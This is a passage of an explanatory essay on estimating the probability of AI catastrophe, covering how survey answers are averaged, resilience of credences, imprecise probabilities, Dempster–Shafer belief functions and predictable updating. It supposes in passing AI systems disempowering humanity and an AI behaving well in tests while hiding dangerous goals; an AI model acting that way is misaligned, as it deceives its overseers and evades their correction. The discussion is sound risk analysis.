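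Bates explains the skew by saying that high and low draws don't cancel out when people multiply probabilities. This is true of the typical result but not of the mean. Six premises at 60% each give 4.7%. Replacing one of them with 20% lowers the result to 1.6%, and replacing it with 100% raises it to 7.8%. Both changes are 3.1 percentage points, so the mean is still 4.7%. The geometric mean falls, however, because it depends on ratios, and the low draw divides the result by three while the high draw raises it by only two thirds.

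The simulation wasn't needed to find the arithmetic mean. If the draws for different premises are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. After a critic pointed this out, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers and got 9.74%. Missing answers probably account for the small difference from the simulation's result.

The 18.7% in the table is higher because its averages are geometric means of the odds, and answers close to 100% pull those means upwards. Taking geometric means before multiplying gives 18.7%, and taking one after multiplying gives 1.6%. Ordinary averages give about 9.7% in either order. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from how the essay averages the answers, and allowing for uncertainty doesn't by itself lower the probability of catastrophe.

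### Which mean gives one person's credence

Critics objected that 1.6% is the wrong number for anyone to bet on. The essay converts each risk to odds before taking the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. This avoids one fault of taking the geometric mean of probabilities, which is that the results may not add up to 100%. In the example with three models, the geometric mean of probabilities gives 1.7% for catastrophe and 79% for no catastrophe, while using odds gives 2.1% and 97.9%.

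But the geometric mean of odds still breaks the rules of probability, as one critic's example with two coins shows. You win if both coins land heads. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands on one particular side 98% of the time, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is 1% if B favours tails and 49% if it favours heads. The ordinary mean of these is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Yet the same geometric method gives each coin a 50% chance of heads, and because the coins are independent, the chance that both land heads should be 25%.

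Bates replied that there are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds when combining forecasts, and that the simulated results are somewhat like forecasts. Bates preferred it only weakly, and thought any single average would distract from the distribution. The defence has some merit if the 1.6% summarises what a group believes, since pooling different people's estimates is a separate problem from averaging one person's models. But the essay treats the simulated results as worlds we might be living in, and concludes that a low-risk world is more likely than not. A reader who accepts those worlds and their weights should have a credence of 9.65%.

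### Answers that belong together

Critics also objected to mixing different people's answers in the same simulated result, which changes the arithmetic mean too. Suppose one person gives each of the six premises 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for the first and 94% for the second. If you think the two are equally likely to be right about all six premises, your credence is 47%. If you shuffle their answers as the simulation did, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every result includes at least one 10%.

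Several of Carlsmith's premises depend on how hard AI is to control, so a person who is wrong about one is probably wrong about others. Shuffling would be right only if these errors were unrelated.

When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, so shuffling the answers had lowered it by nearly half. Shuffling lowered the geometric mean less, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Bates called correlation the biggest limitation of the essay but thought an error of this size was tolerable when people's uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. That is a fair defence of the claim that the distribution is skewed, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether their credence should be nearer 17% or 10%.

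### Where learning would help

Despite these objections, the shape of a distribution is still useful because it shows what would be worth finding out. Bates compared AI risk to the risk of a house fire. Houses in an area have an average fire risk of 10% a year, but an incompetent electrician wired some of them. Those have a 50% risk, and the rest have a 1% risk. An insurer who can't tell them apart has to base the premium on 10%. An owner should find out who did the wiring, because a house wired by that electrician needs rewiring at once, while any other needs almost nothing. If every house had a 10% risk, learning who did the wiring would not change the owner's estimate.

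To find which uncertainty was most worth resolving, Bates compared the simulated results under 3% with those over 35%. The answers about incentives to build AGI were similar in both groups, so learning more about incentives would do little to distinguish them. The answers about whether AI systems that gain some power would go on to disempower nearly everyone were very different, and the most useful thing to learn was whether that probability was below about 50%. The self-described experts also differed most from the whole sample on this question, averaging 76% compared with 57% for the whole sample.

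These comparisons describe the opinions of 42 people, and research might not be able to settle the question they disagree about most. But a person can compare their own models in the same way, by asking which premise would have to be different for their low-risk model to be right instead of their high-risk one, and then looking for evidence about that premise.

Sandberg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they updated their estimates on the absence of visible aliens. Their median estimate of the fraction of suitable planets where life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on how they modelled that evidence. Their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime fell by at most half. The first estimate changed more because it was far more uncertain before the update.

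### Two people at 10%

The resilience of a credence is how little it would move if relevant new evidence came in. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends stating a precise estimate and its resilience separately. Rounding a best guess of 37% to "roughly 0.4", or calling the event "fairly unlikely", throws information away. Someone with that estimate can say 37% and add how far they would expect another hour's thought to move it.

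Suppose Nora and Omar both give AI catastrophe a 10% probability. Nora is sure that the chance is 10%, as she would be about drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls in 100. Omar gives 90% of his weight to a model in which the risk is 1%, and 10% to a model in which it is 91%. His mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%, so he would accept the same bets as Nora.

They then hear an argument that both consider five times as likely if Omar's high-risk model is right as it would be if his low-risk model were right. Omar's weights on the low-risk and high-risk models go from a ratio of 90 to 10 to a ratio of 90 to 50, or 64.3% and 35.7%. His new credence is 0.643 × 1% + 0.357 × 91%, which is about 33%. Nora stays at 10%, because she gives no weight to either model and the argument provides no other reason to doubt her figure.

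A third person, Priya, gives equal weight to risks of 5% and 15%. The table shows what happens to all three people's estimates if the argument favours the higher-risk model five to one, and if it favours the lower-risk model five to one.

| Person | Before | Argument favours higher risk | Argument favours lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora: certain of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Priya: 5% or 15% | 10% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
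| Omar: 1% or 91% | 10% | 33% | 3% |

The argument is equally strong in every row, and all three people start with the same credence. They move by different amounts because they spread the risk differently across the models that the argument helps to distinguish. So if we know only that someone's credence is 10%, we can't tell how far a good argument should move them.

A wide spread doesn't mean that every argument should have a large effect. If an argument is equally probable under both of Omar's models, he should stay at 10% however eloquent it is. He may also be unable to get evidence that favors one model over the other until somebody builds the systems they describe. His credence would then be resilient for now, even though he is very unsure which model is right.

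Nora's certainty would be reasonable about a draw from an urn, but it is hard to justify for AI. To be certain of a 10% risk, she would have to know that no discovery about AI systems or their developers could show the risk to be higher or lower. If she refuses to change her estimate because she regards 10% as moderate, she is assuming that a moderate estimate must be well supported.

### Wide error bars and 50%

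Omar's 10% already takes account of his uncertainty about the models, so moving it towards 50% because he is unsure would count that uncertainty twice. A range from 1% to 91% is also compatible with very different credences. If Omar reversed his weights, the range would be the same but his credence would be 82%.

New doubts can change a person's credence by leading them to give weight to models they had left out. If someone relied entirely on the 1% model and then gave the 91% model a tenth of the weight, their credence would rise from 1% to 10%. But if Nora began to doubt her 10% and gave half her weight to a model with a 1% risk, her credence would fall to 5.5%, which is further from 50%. Whether the credence rises or falls depends on the risk in the added models, just as doubt about a single argument moves a person towards their fallback.

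Someone who has no idea whether any given safeguard will work need not put the probability of catastrophe at 50%. If destruction requires four independent safeguards to fail, and each has an even chance of failing, its probability is 6.25%. Grossi argues that the relationships between the safeguards should make the figure higher.

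## Using ranges or belief functions instead of one number

Omar could state a single credence of 10% because he was willing to put a weight on each of his models. Many people doubt that the evidence about AI justifies any particular weights. They can give no number, give a range, or report the strength of the evidence on each side separately.

### The case against giving a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely developers are to build superintelligent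 AI or lose control of it. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate the risk of impacts larger than any they have seen. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) put it at 0.38%.

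Narayanan and Kapoor care about legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government that restricts open release of AI models burdens people who could reasonably reject the estimate behind the policy, so it owes them an explanation. They also doubt that officials interpret the numbers consistently. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times higher than any figure Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. They want governments to choose policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible.

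A commenter on the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. The commenter thought policies should also do good on balance if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political view, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

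### What a decision reveals about a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that giving a probability to a unique event is fine in principle. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. He would give 50% to heads on a fair coin, and also to one of two arbitrarily labelled outcomes of a process he knew nothing about. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence the 50% is based on can ask. Like Lewis, he thinks words such as "unlikely" throw away information.

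People have to act even when they refuse to give a probability, and Alexander thinks their actions imply one. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* quotes an older passage in which he imagines NASA warning the president that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of alien visits, but would probably alert the military, and wouldn't alert banana plantations. Alexander infers that the president judges the aliens more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. The essay argues instead that the president would think of possible actions, look for objections to each and keep whichever survived best. That may well be how people decide, but "alerting the plantations won't accomplish anything" is an objection only if aliens are unlikely to want bananas.

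We still learn much less about someone's credence from a decision than from a stated number. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million. Someone who cares only about expected cost should pay for it if they think the chance of the loss is above 2%. If they pay, we learn that their credence is at least 2%, but not whether it is 3% or 60%. If they also have a legal or moral duty to take the precaution, we may learn nothing about their credence.

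The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, points out that this doesn't show that the distribution represents what the person believes.

### A set of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a precise probability to every claim under consideration. The functions are like members of a committee, and the person with the imprecise credence believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities of AI catastrophe range from 1% to 40%, the person believes that catastrophe is less likely than not, because every member does, but has no view on whether it is more likely than 10%.

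This person differs from Omar, because they give the members no weights and so have no average. When evidence comes in, each member updates by Bayes' rule. If they all agree on a likelihood ratio of 3, the range of 1% to 40% becomes about 3% to 67%:

| Committee member | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
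| 40% | 2 to 3 | 6 to 3 | 66.7% |

The range grows from 39 percentage points to 64, but the members are no further apart in log odds. Strong evidence would bring them together in percentage terms. After ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, every member would be above 99.8%. Members may also have different ratios for the same argument. If the ratio is 1 for the 1% member and 5 for the 40% member, the original range of 1% to 40% becomes 1% to 77%.

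A range can show a difference in knowledge that a single number does not. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe an unfamiliar, oddly shaped object with sides marked A and B. Someone about to throw it might give side A a probability range of 10% to 90%, but give heads on a fair coin exactly 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls imprecise models a natural way to overcome some problems with precise ones.

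Weatherson (2015) offers another reason to prefer ranges. The philosopher Gordon Belot described problems that no method of forming beliefs seems likely to solve, yet a person with precise credences must be certain in advance of getting them right. Weatherson argues that this overconfidence objection to precise credences doesn't extend neatly to people with imprecise credences, who can be more modest about their chances of success.

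Giving a range means choosing two numbers instead of one, and both may be arbitrary. It is hard to say why the range for AI catastrophe should be 1% to 40% rather than 0.5% to 45%. DiGiovanni accepts that any exact boundary is partly arbitrary, because people's beliefs are vaguer than any interval, but he still thinks an interval is less arbitrary than a single number. How much the endpoints matter depends on the person's decision rule, since some rules use only the endpoints.

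### Inertia and dilation

Someone who feels they know nothing about AI catastrophe might allow every probability between 0 and 1. Evidence can then never narrow their range. A likelihood ratio of 3, for example, raises 25% to 50%, but it also raises 10% to 25%. Each probability in the range is where some starting probability ends up, so the range stays the same. Philosophers call this problem inertia. Peter Walley, a statistician who worked out much of the mathematics of imprecise probability, discussed it in his 1991 book on the subject.

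In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard treats inertia as a reason not to hold the widest range, even when one has no relevant evidence. She also argues that such a range conflicts with plausible comparisons of confidence. A person whose range for AI catastrophe is 0 to 1 couldn't say that catastrophe is less likely than getting at least one head in ten tosses of a fair coin. The philosopher James Joyce, who defended imprecise credences in 2010, accepted that a person with the widest range can't learn, because he thought learning requires some prior opinion about how evidence should change one's beliefs.

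Excluding 0% and 100% from the range avoids inertia. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would change a range of 0.1% to 99.9% into one of about 50% to almost 100%. But for given evidence, the new lower end depends entirely on where the person set the old one.

Evidence can also make a range wider, which statisticians call dilation. Roger White used a coin example to argue against imprecise credences in 2010. To apply it to AI, imagine that somebody knows whether a catastrophe is coming. They write "catastrophe" on one side of a fair coin and "no catastrophe" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side, and then paint over the coin's original markings. A person with a range of 1% to 40% for catastrophe gives heads a probability of exactly 50%. The coin then lands with "catastrophe" showing, so it has landed heads if, and only if, a catastrophe is coming. A committee member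 who gives catastrophe a probability p now calculates:

P(heads | "catastrophe" shows) = 0.5p / [0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)] = p

The person's credence in heads has gone from exactly 50% to a range of 1% to 40%. If "no catastrophe" had shown, it would have become 60% to 99%. White thought it absurd for a person to know that looking at the coin will make their opinion about heads less definite, whichever side is showing. Joyce replied that the person should have a vague opinion after looking, because whether the coin landed heads now depends on a question they know little about.

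Dilation can happen without a trick coin. Suppose a safety technique has worked on half of the AI systems developers have tried it on, and a person gives it a 50% chance of working on the next. They then learn that it will work on that system if and only if a disputed theory of how AI systems acquire goals is true. If they had considered the two questions unrelated and given the theory a probability of 10% to 80%, their credence that the technique will work also becomes 10% to 80%.

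### Choosing with a range

A person with a single credence can choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If the person has a range instead, an option may have the lowest expected cost at one end of the range and the highest at the other. Suppose a government puts the probability of an AI disaster at 1% to 40%, and the disaster would cost 100 units. A ban costs 25 units and prevents the disaster. Light regulation costs 14 units and halves the damage.

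| Option | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 | 40 |
| Light regulation | 14.5 | 34 |
| Ban | 25 | 25 |

The main decision rules give five different answers:

| Rule | Answer here | A cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range | All three allowed | It gives little guidance when the range is wide |
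| E-admissibility: allow only options that are best at some probability in the range | No action or a ban | It rejects compromises that limit the loss |
| Worst case: choose the option whose highest expected cost is lowest | Ban | Only the most pessimistic probability for each option counts, however weak the case for it |
| Minimax regret: choose the option that can never fall far behind the best one | Light regulation | An option that nobody chooses can change the result |
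| Hurwicz's rule: average each option's best and worst results, using a chosen weight | No action, with equal weights | The weight may be as arbitrary as a single credence |

Regret is the difference between an option's expected cost and the lowest expected cost available at the same probability. Light regulation has a regret of 13.5 at 1%, where no action is best, and 9 at 40%, where a ban is best. Its largest regret is 13.5, compared with 15 for no action and 24 for a ban, so light regulation is best under the rule. Ruling out a ban would change this result, even though the ban wasn't the best option, because the largest regret from no action would fall to 6, below the 13.5 for light regulation.

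The government's range is compatible with either doing nothing or banning the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor advise adopting policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, which amounts to judging policies at the bottom of the range, while applying the worst-case rule here means judging them at the top. People who agree on the evidence and the range can still disagree about policy because they use different rules.

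Maximality also lets people turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga raised this objection to imprecise credences in 2010. Suppose someone with a range of 45% to 65% for a claim is offered a bet that wins $11 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. They may decline, because the bet loses money on average at 65%. They may also decline a second bet that wins $11 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, because that one loses money on average at 45%. Taking both would have won them $1 either way. DiGiovanni maintains that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid mistakes like this without acting against their preferences. Here they could treat the two bets as one decision.

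### The debate over imprecision and unawareness

DiGiovanni defends imprecision as a way to suspend judgement, and his main example is a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up and governments time to prepare. It might also come too early for researchers to study the systems that matter, or hold back careful developers while reckless ones continue. He describes someone who has thought hard about these effects and can't say whether a pause is more likely to reduce existential risk or to increase it, but who doesn't think the two are equally likely either.

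Someone who is exactly balanced at 50% and someone who has suspended judgement can respond differently to a little more evidence. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. If that number rises to 40,000, the first person should now slightly favour a pause, but the second may stay undecided. If the second person's range is 45% to 65% and the new signatures have a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the range moves to about 46% to 66%, which still includes 50%.

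DiGiovanni agrees that such a person must do something. They could give a best guess if pressed, but he doesn't think that guess would be their real belief. When maximality allows several options, they can decide on other grounds, such as a duty to stop an ongoing wrong. In a later series of posts, he argued that the difficulty is more fundamental because of unawareness, meaning that many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us.

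*A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in an Effective Altruism Forum competition, applies the rule to a range of 45% to 65% for the claim that a pause reduces existential risk. Supporting a pause is better than opposing it at 65% and worse at 45%, so maximality allows people to support it, oppose it or do nothing. The note objects that the rule uses only the two ends of the range. Someone may have chosen 45% to 65%, rather than a range centred on 50%, because they thought the case for a pause was somewhat stronger, and the rule ignores this. The note also says that searching for a scenario in which each option fails resembles motivated reasoning.

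The note overstates its case when it says that maximality gives the same result as exactly even odds, because the extra signatures would settle the matter for somebody at 50% but not for somebody with the range. But it is right that the rule discards information, and it suggests that defenders of imprecision could present maximality as a principle of caution or find another rule. Other critics replied that people trying to do the most good should act as though their probabilities were precise. DiGiovanni can answer that they have no reason to pick one precise number over its neighbours, but his opponents can reply that he also has no reason to pick the exact ends of his range.

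Most of this debate is about whether particular actions help rather than how likely catastrophe is. A person could have a narrow probability range for AI catastrophe and still have no idea whether a pause would make it more or less likely.

### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting the evidence for catastrophe separately from the evidence against it. The brief, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

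Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in a star, which is how strongly the evidence supports rolling one, is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because two sides are blank and at most four can have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you assume that those sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

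Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N.

There can be strong evidence for a claim and none against it. If Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, Lohn would assign 80% Belief to his guilt but none to his innocence, because her possible unreliability isn't evidence that he is innocent. The remaining 20% is ignorance. Adding it to the Belief in his guilt gives a Plausibility of 100%.

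An expert who says 25% might mean several things. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] would mean they claim to know everything relevant and think the evidence is mostly against catastrophe. The triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75] would mean they have some evidence for catastrophe, none against it, and a great deal they don't know. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

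### Combining two experts

Lohn's worked example has two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are certain about the rest too, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Assuming that the experts are independent, Lohn multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

| | Expert B: catastrophe, 0.2 | Expert B: no catastrophe, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: catastrophe, 0.15** | 0.03, agree | 0.12, conflict |
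| **Expert A: no catastrophe, 0.85** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agree |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Since neither expert admitted any ignorance, the Plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

Experts at 15% and 20% combine to about 4%, which may seem strange. Lohn explains that both are providing evidence against catastrophe, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but this assumes they started at 50%. If they both started at 5% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, both have found evidence *for* catastrophe. Multiplying their likelihood ratios of about 3.4 and 4.8 then raises the 5% to about 46%. The combined estimate therefore depends on what the experts believed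 before they looked at the evidence.

The result also depends on how much ignorance the triplets include. If the experts assign everything beyond their 15% and 20% to ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. These don't conflict, so both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If an analyst instead considers each expert only 30% reliable, the original triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The rules then nearly agree, with a Belief of about 0.08 and a Plausibility of just under 0.6.

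Neither rule is suitable for experts who have read the same articles, because they aren't independent. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of the two experts' figures and rescales the results. With the 30% reliability, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between the two experts' figures.

### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn connects triplets to ordinary estimates with the formula p = C/(C + N). For the die this gives (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3, which is right if the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. He also applies it to [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which gives 25% even though 99.6% of the triplet is ignorance. That answer depends entirely on the ratio between two tiny amounts of evidence.

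A footnote in the brief says that ignorance works like a 50% prior. If it did, half of the ignorance would go to each side, and the probability would be 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The formula instead assumes that everything the expert doesn't know would divide in the same proportion as the little they do know.

The formula assigns a claim a probability of 100% whenever there is some evidence for it and none against it. Mrs Peacock's accusation, [0.8, 0, 0.2], makes Mustard's guilt certain even though there is a one-in-five chance that she is unreliable. So does [0.001, 0, 0.999], where there is hardly any evidence of guilt. With no evidence on either side, the formula divides zero by zero.

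A more general conversion would use the reader's fallback, as Ord and colleagues' formula for arguments that may be flawed does:

p = C + I × fallback

With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the probability is about 1.1% for a fallback of 1% and about 50% for a fallback of 50%. An expert who says 20% and is 30% reliable has the triplet [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. With a fallback of 5%, the reader's probability should be 9.5%. Lohn's formula returns the expert's 20%, without adjusting for the doubt about their reliability.

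This affects one of the brief's more striking claims. Lohn cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. If the ignorance is instead split equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, these triplets give 50% and 25%, only a twofold difference. People can still agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it, but his example doesn't show that this could explain so large a gap.

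### Limits of belief functions

Lohn acknowledges that there are several rules for combining evidence, that they can produce "strange and varied outcomes", and that this is an important shortcoming. In a famous example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything the doctors disagree about, so it gives a 100% chance of a tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

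Belief and Plausibility are still hard to estimate. Lohn describes both as attempts to "quantify the unknowable" and thinks officials should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. They may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice estimating, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and the two extra questions help with this even if nobody combines the answers with a formula.

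Lohn also warns against always treating Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest possible probabilities. The earlier range of 1% to 40% corresponds to the triplet [0.01, 0.6, 0.39]. In Dempster–Shafer theory, one way to represent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 is [2/3, 0, 1/3]. Combining this evidence with any precise credence by Dempster's rule triples the odds, just as Bayes' rule does. Combining it with the triplet for the range gives a Belief of 45% and a Plausibility of 67%, whereas updating the set of probabilities gave 3% to 67%. The upper figures match, but someone who read the 45% as the lowest reasonable probability would ignore committee members who are still at 3%.

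In a 1990 paper that Lohn cites, the computer scientist Judea Pearl praised belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence, close to the way people summarise what they observe. But he found that using them to update incomplete knowledge can violate basic patterns of plausible reasoning, and that the resulting beliefs can't support rational decisions. He thought simpler methods based on likelihoods were a serious alternative for pooling evidence.

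## What today's credence implies about tomorrow's

Most of the evidence about AI catastrophe hasn't arrived yet. Developers will build more capable systems, researchers will test them, and some of the systems will misbehave. Nobody knows what this evidence will show, but a person's credence today limits how they can expect that credence to change when the evidence arrives.

### Expected future credence

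A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by their chances, as it did in the earlier example of rapid and slow AI progress. For any claim H and any evidence E:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A person who expects future evidence to raise their credence on average should have raised it already. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

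The rule forbids counting every possible result as support. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the courts' reasoning in 1631. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. By the same rule, a person who takes an AI system's good behaviour in tests as a sign of hidden dangerous goals must take bad behaviour as a sign that it has none. Few people would accept that, so most should treat good behaviour as at least weak evidence of safety.

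### The limit on large increases

The rule also implies that a person can give at most a 1/x chance to their credence ever growing to x times its present size. If their credence is now c, they could write it down when it first reaches xc, or write down their final credence if it never does. The average of what they might write must equal c. If q is the chance of ever reaching xc, the cases where they reach it contribute at least q × xc to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So q × xc is at most c, which means q is at most 1/x.

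| Credence in catastrophe now | Later credence | Greatest chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1% |

In the last two rows, the limit applies to the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99% gives a 0.01% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that chance would have to grow a hundredfold for their risk estimate to fall to 99%. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% allows at most a 10% chance that he will ever come down to 99%. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, so the limit applied to the risk itself means he should give a chance of less than 1% that he will ever put it as high as 1%.

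These are upper limits, and most people should expect less movement. Someone at 1% can have a 10% chance of reaching 10% only if their credence falls to zero in all the other cases.

Carlsmith, whose six premises gave a 5% risk, discussed this limit in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. He applied it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that credence should give at most a one-in-10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. (Thorstad later called his figure too generous, and doubted that estimating AI risk made good methodological sense at all.)

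Similarly, a piece of evidence can multiply a person's credence by at most one divided by the probability they had given to seeing it. If they thought there was an even chance that the next AI model would be as impressive as it turned out to be, seeing it can at most double their P(doom). Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who stays below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the case for AI catastrophe. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and would then go above 1%, they should already be above 0.1%.

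Someone whose estimate has moved past the limit need not move it back. They may have met very surprising evidence, or their old estimate may have been careless. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. Under the rule, they should have given that change at most a one-in-ten-billion chance, but it shows only that they made up the first number on the spot. He advises people whose old figure was wrong to say "oops" and move to the better one.

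### Updates in a predictable direction

A person can often predict which way their credence will move, even though the average change is zero. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won yesterday's election, and is about to open a newspaper, has a 99% chance of becoming more confident. They can't go to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the paper will report a loss and their credence will fall to zero. The average change is zero because a 99% chance of gaining one point offsets a 1% chance of losing 99 points.

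*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis 2023) shows that ordinary news works in the same way, using the example of the French presidential election of 2022. A forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance three months beforehand should have expected the next piece of news to favour him. Good news might have raised their estimate to 63%, while bad news, being more surprising, might have lowered it to 54%. The expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. A forecaster's estimate can therefore rise in small steps for months without the forecaster making a mistake.

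Yudkowsky complained that people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis accepts that steady drift in a forecast can come from underconfidence or updating too slowly, but thinks it is weak evidence of either. He is also unimpressed when the crowd later moves towards someone's view. If well-informed forecasters correctly give ten events a 90% chance each, and someone else gives each of them 99%, the crowd will move towards the overconfident person about nine times out of ten.

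Credences also drift when a forecast has a fixed deadline. If a person gives extinction a 10% probability over the next ten years, with the same risk each year, their credence should fall to about 5% after five safe years and about 1% after nine. Each year's decline offsets the roughly 1% chance that extinction happens that year and the credence jumps to 100%. Nobody would be left to record that jump, so any record of credences that survives will show only the decline.

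### Carlsmith's mistake about his own future

Carlsmith wrote his 2023 essay because he had noticed that many people who weren't worried about AI catastrophe become worried after trying a new, better model. This makes sense if they hadn't expected the model to be so good. But people who had expected this learn little from trying the model, so they should have been worried beforehand.

His main example is GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time. In it, someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would give catastrophe a 50% probability if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. That credence has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32.

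People go wrong when they answer without really imagining the model. The person might guess that seeing a scary GPT-6 would put them at 20%, which makes their credence now 18%. If they then try the model and jump to 50%, they have contradicted themselves, and somebody could profit from it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Expecting the ticket to be worth $20 if GPT-6 turned out to be scary, they would have agreed in advance to sell it for $30 in that case. When the time comes, they think it is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

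Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own report. He had given 65% to advanced AI systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070, and 5% to catastrophe, which required them. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so he had implied that if he ever faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He expected to be much more frightened than that, and he decided that 5% was too low. He soon more than doubled his estimate, a change that should have had less than a 50% chance under the 1/x limit.

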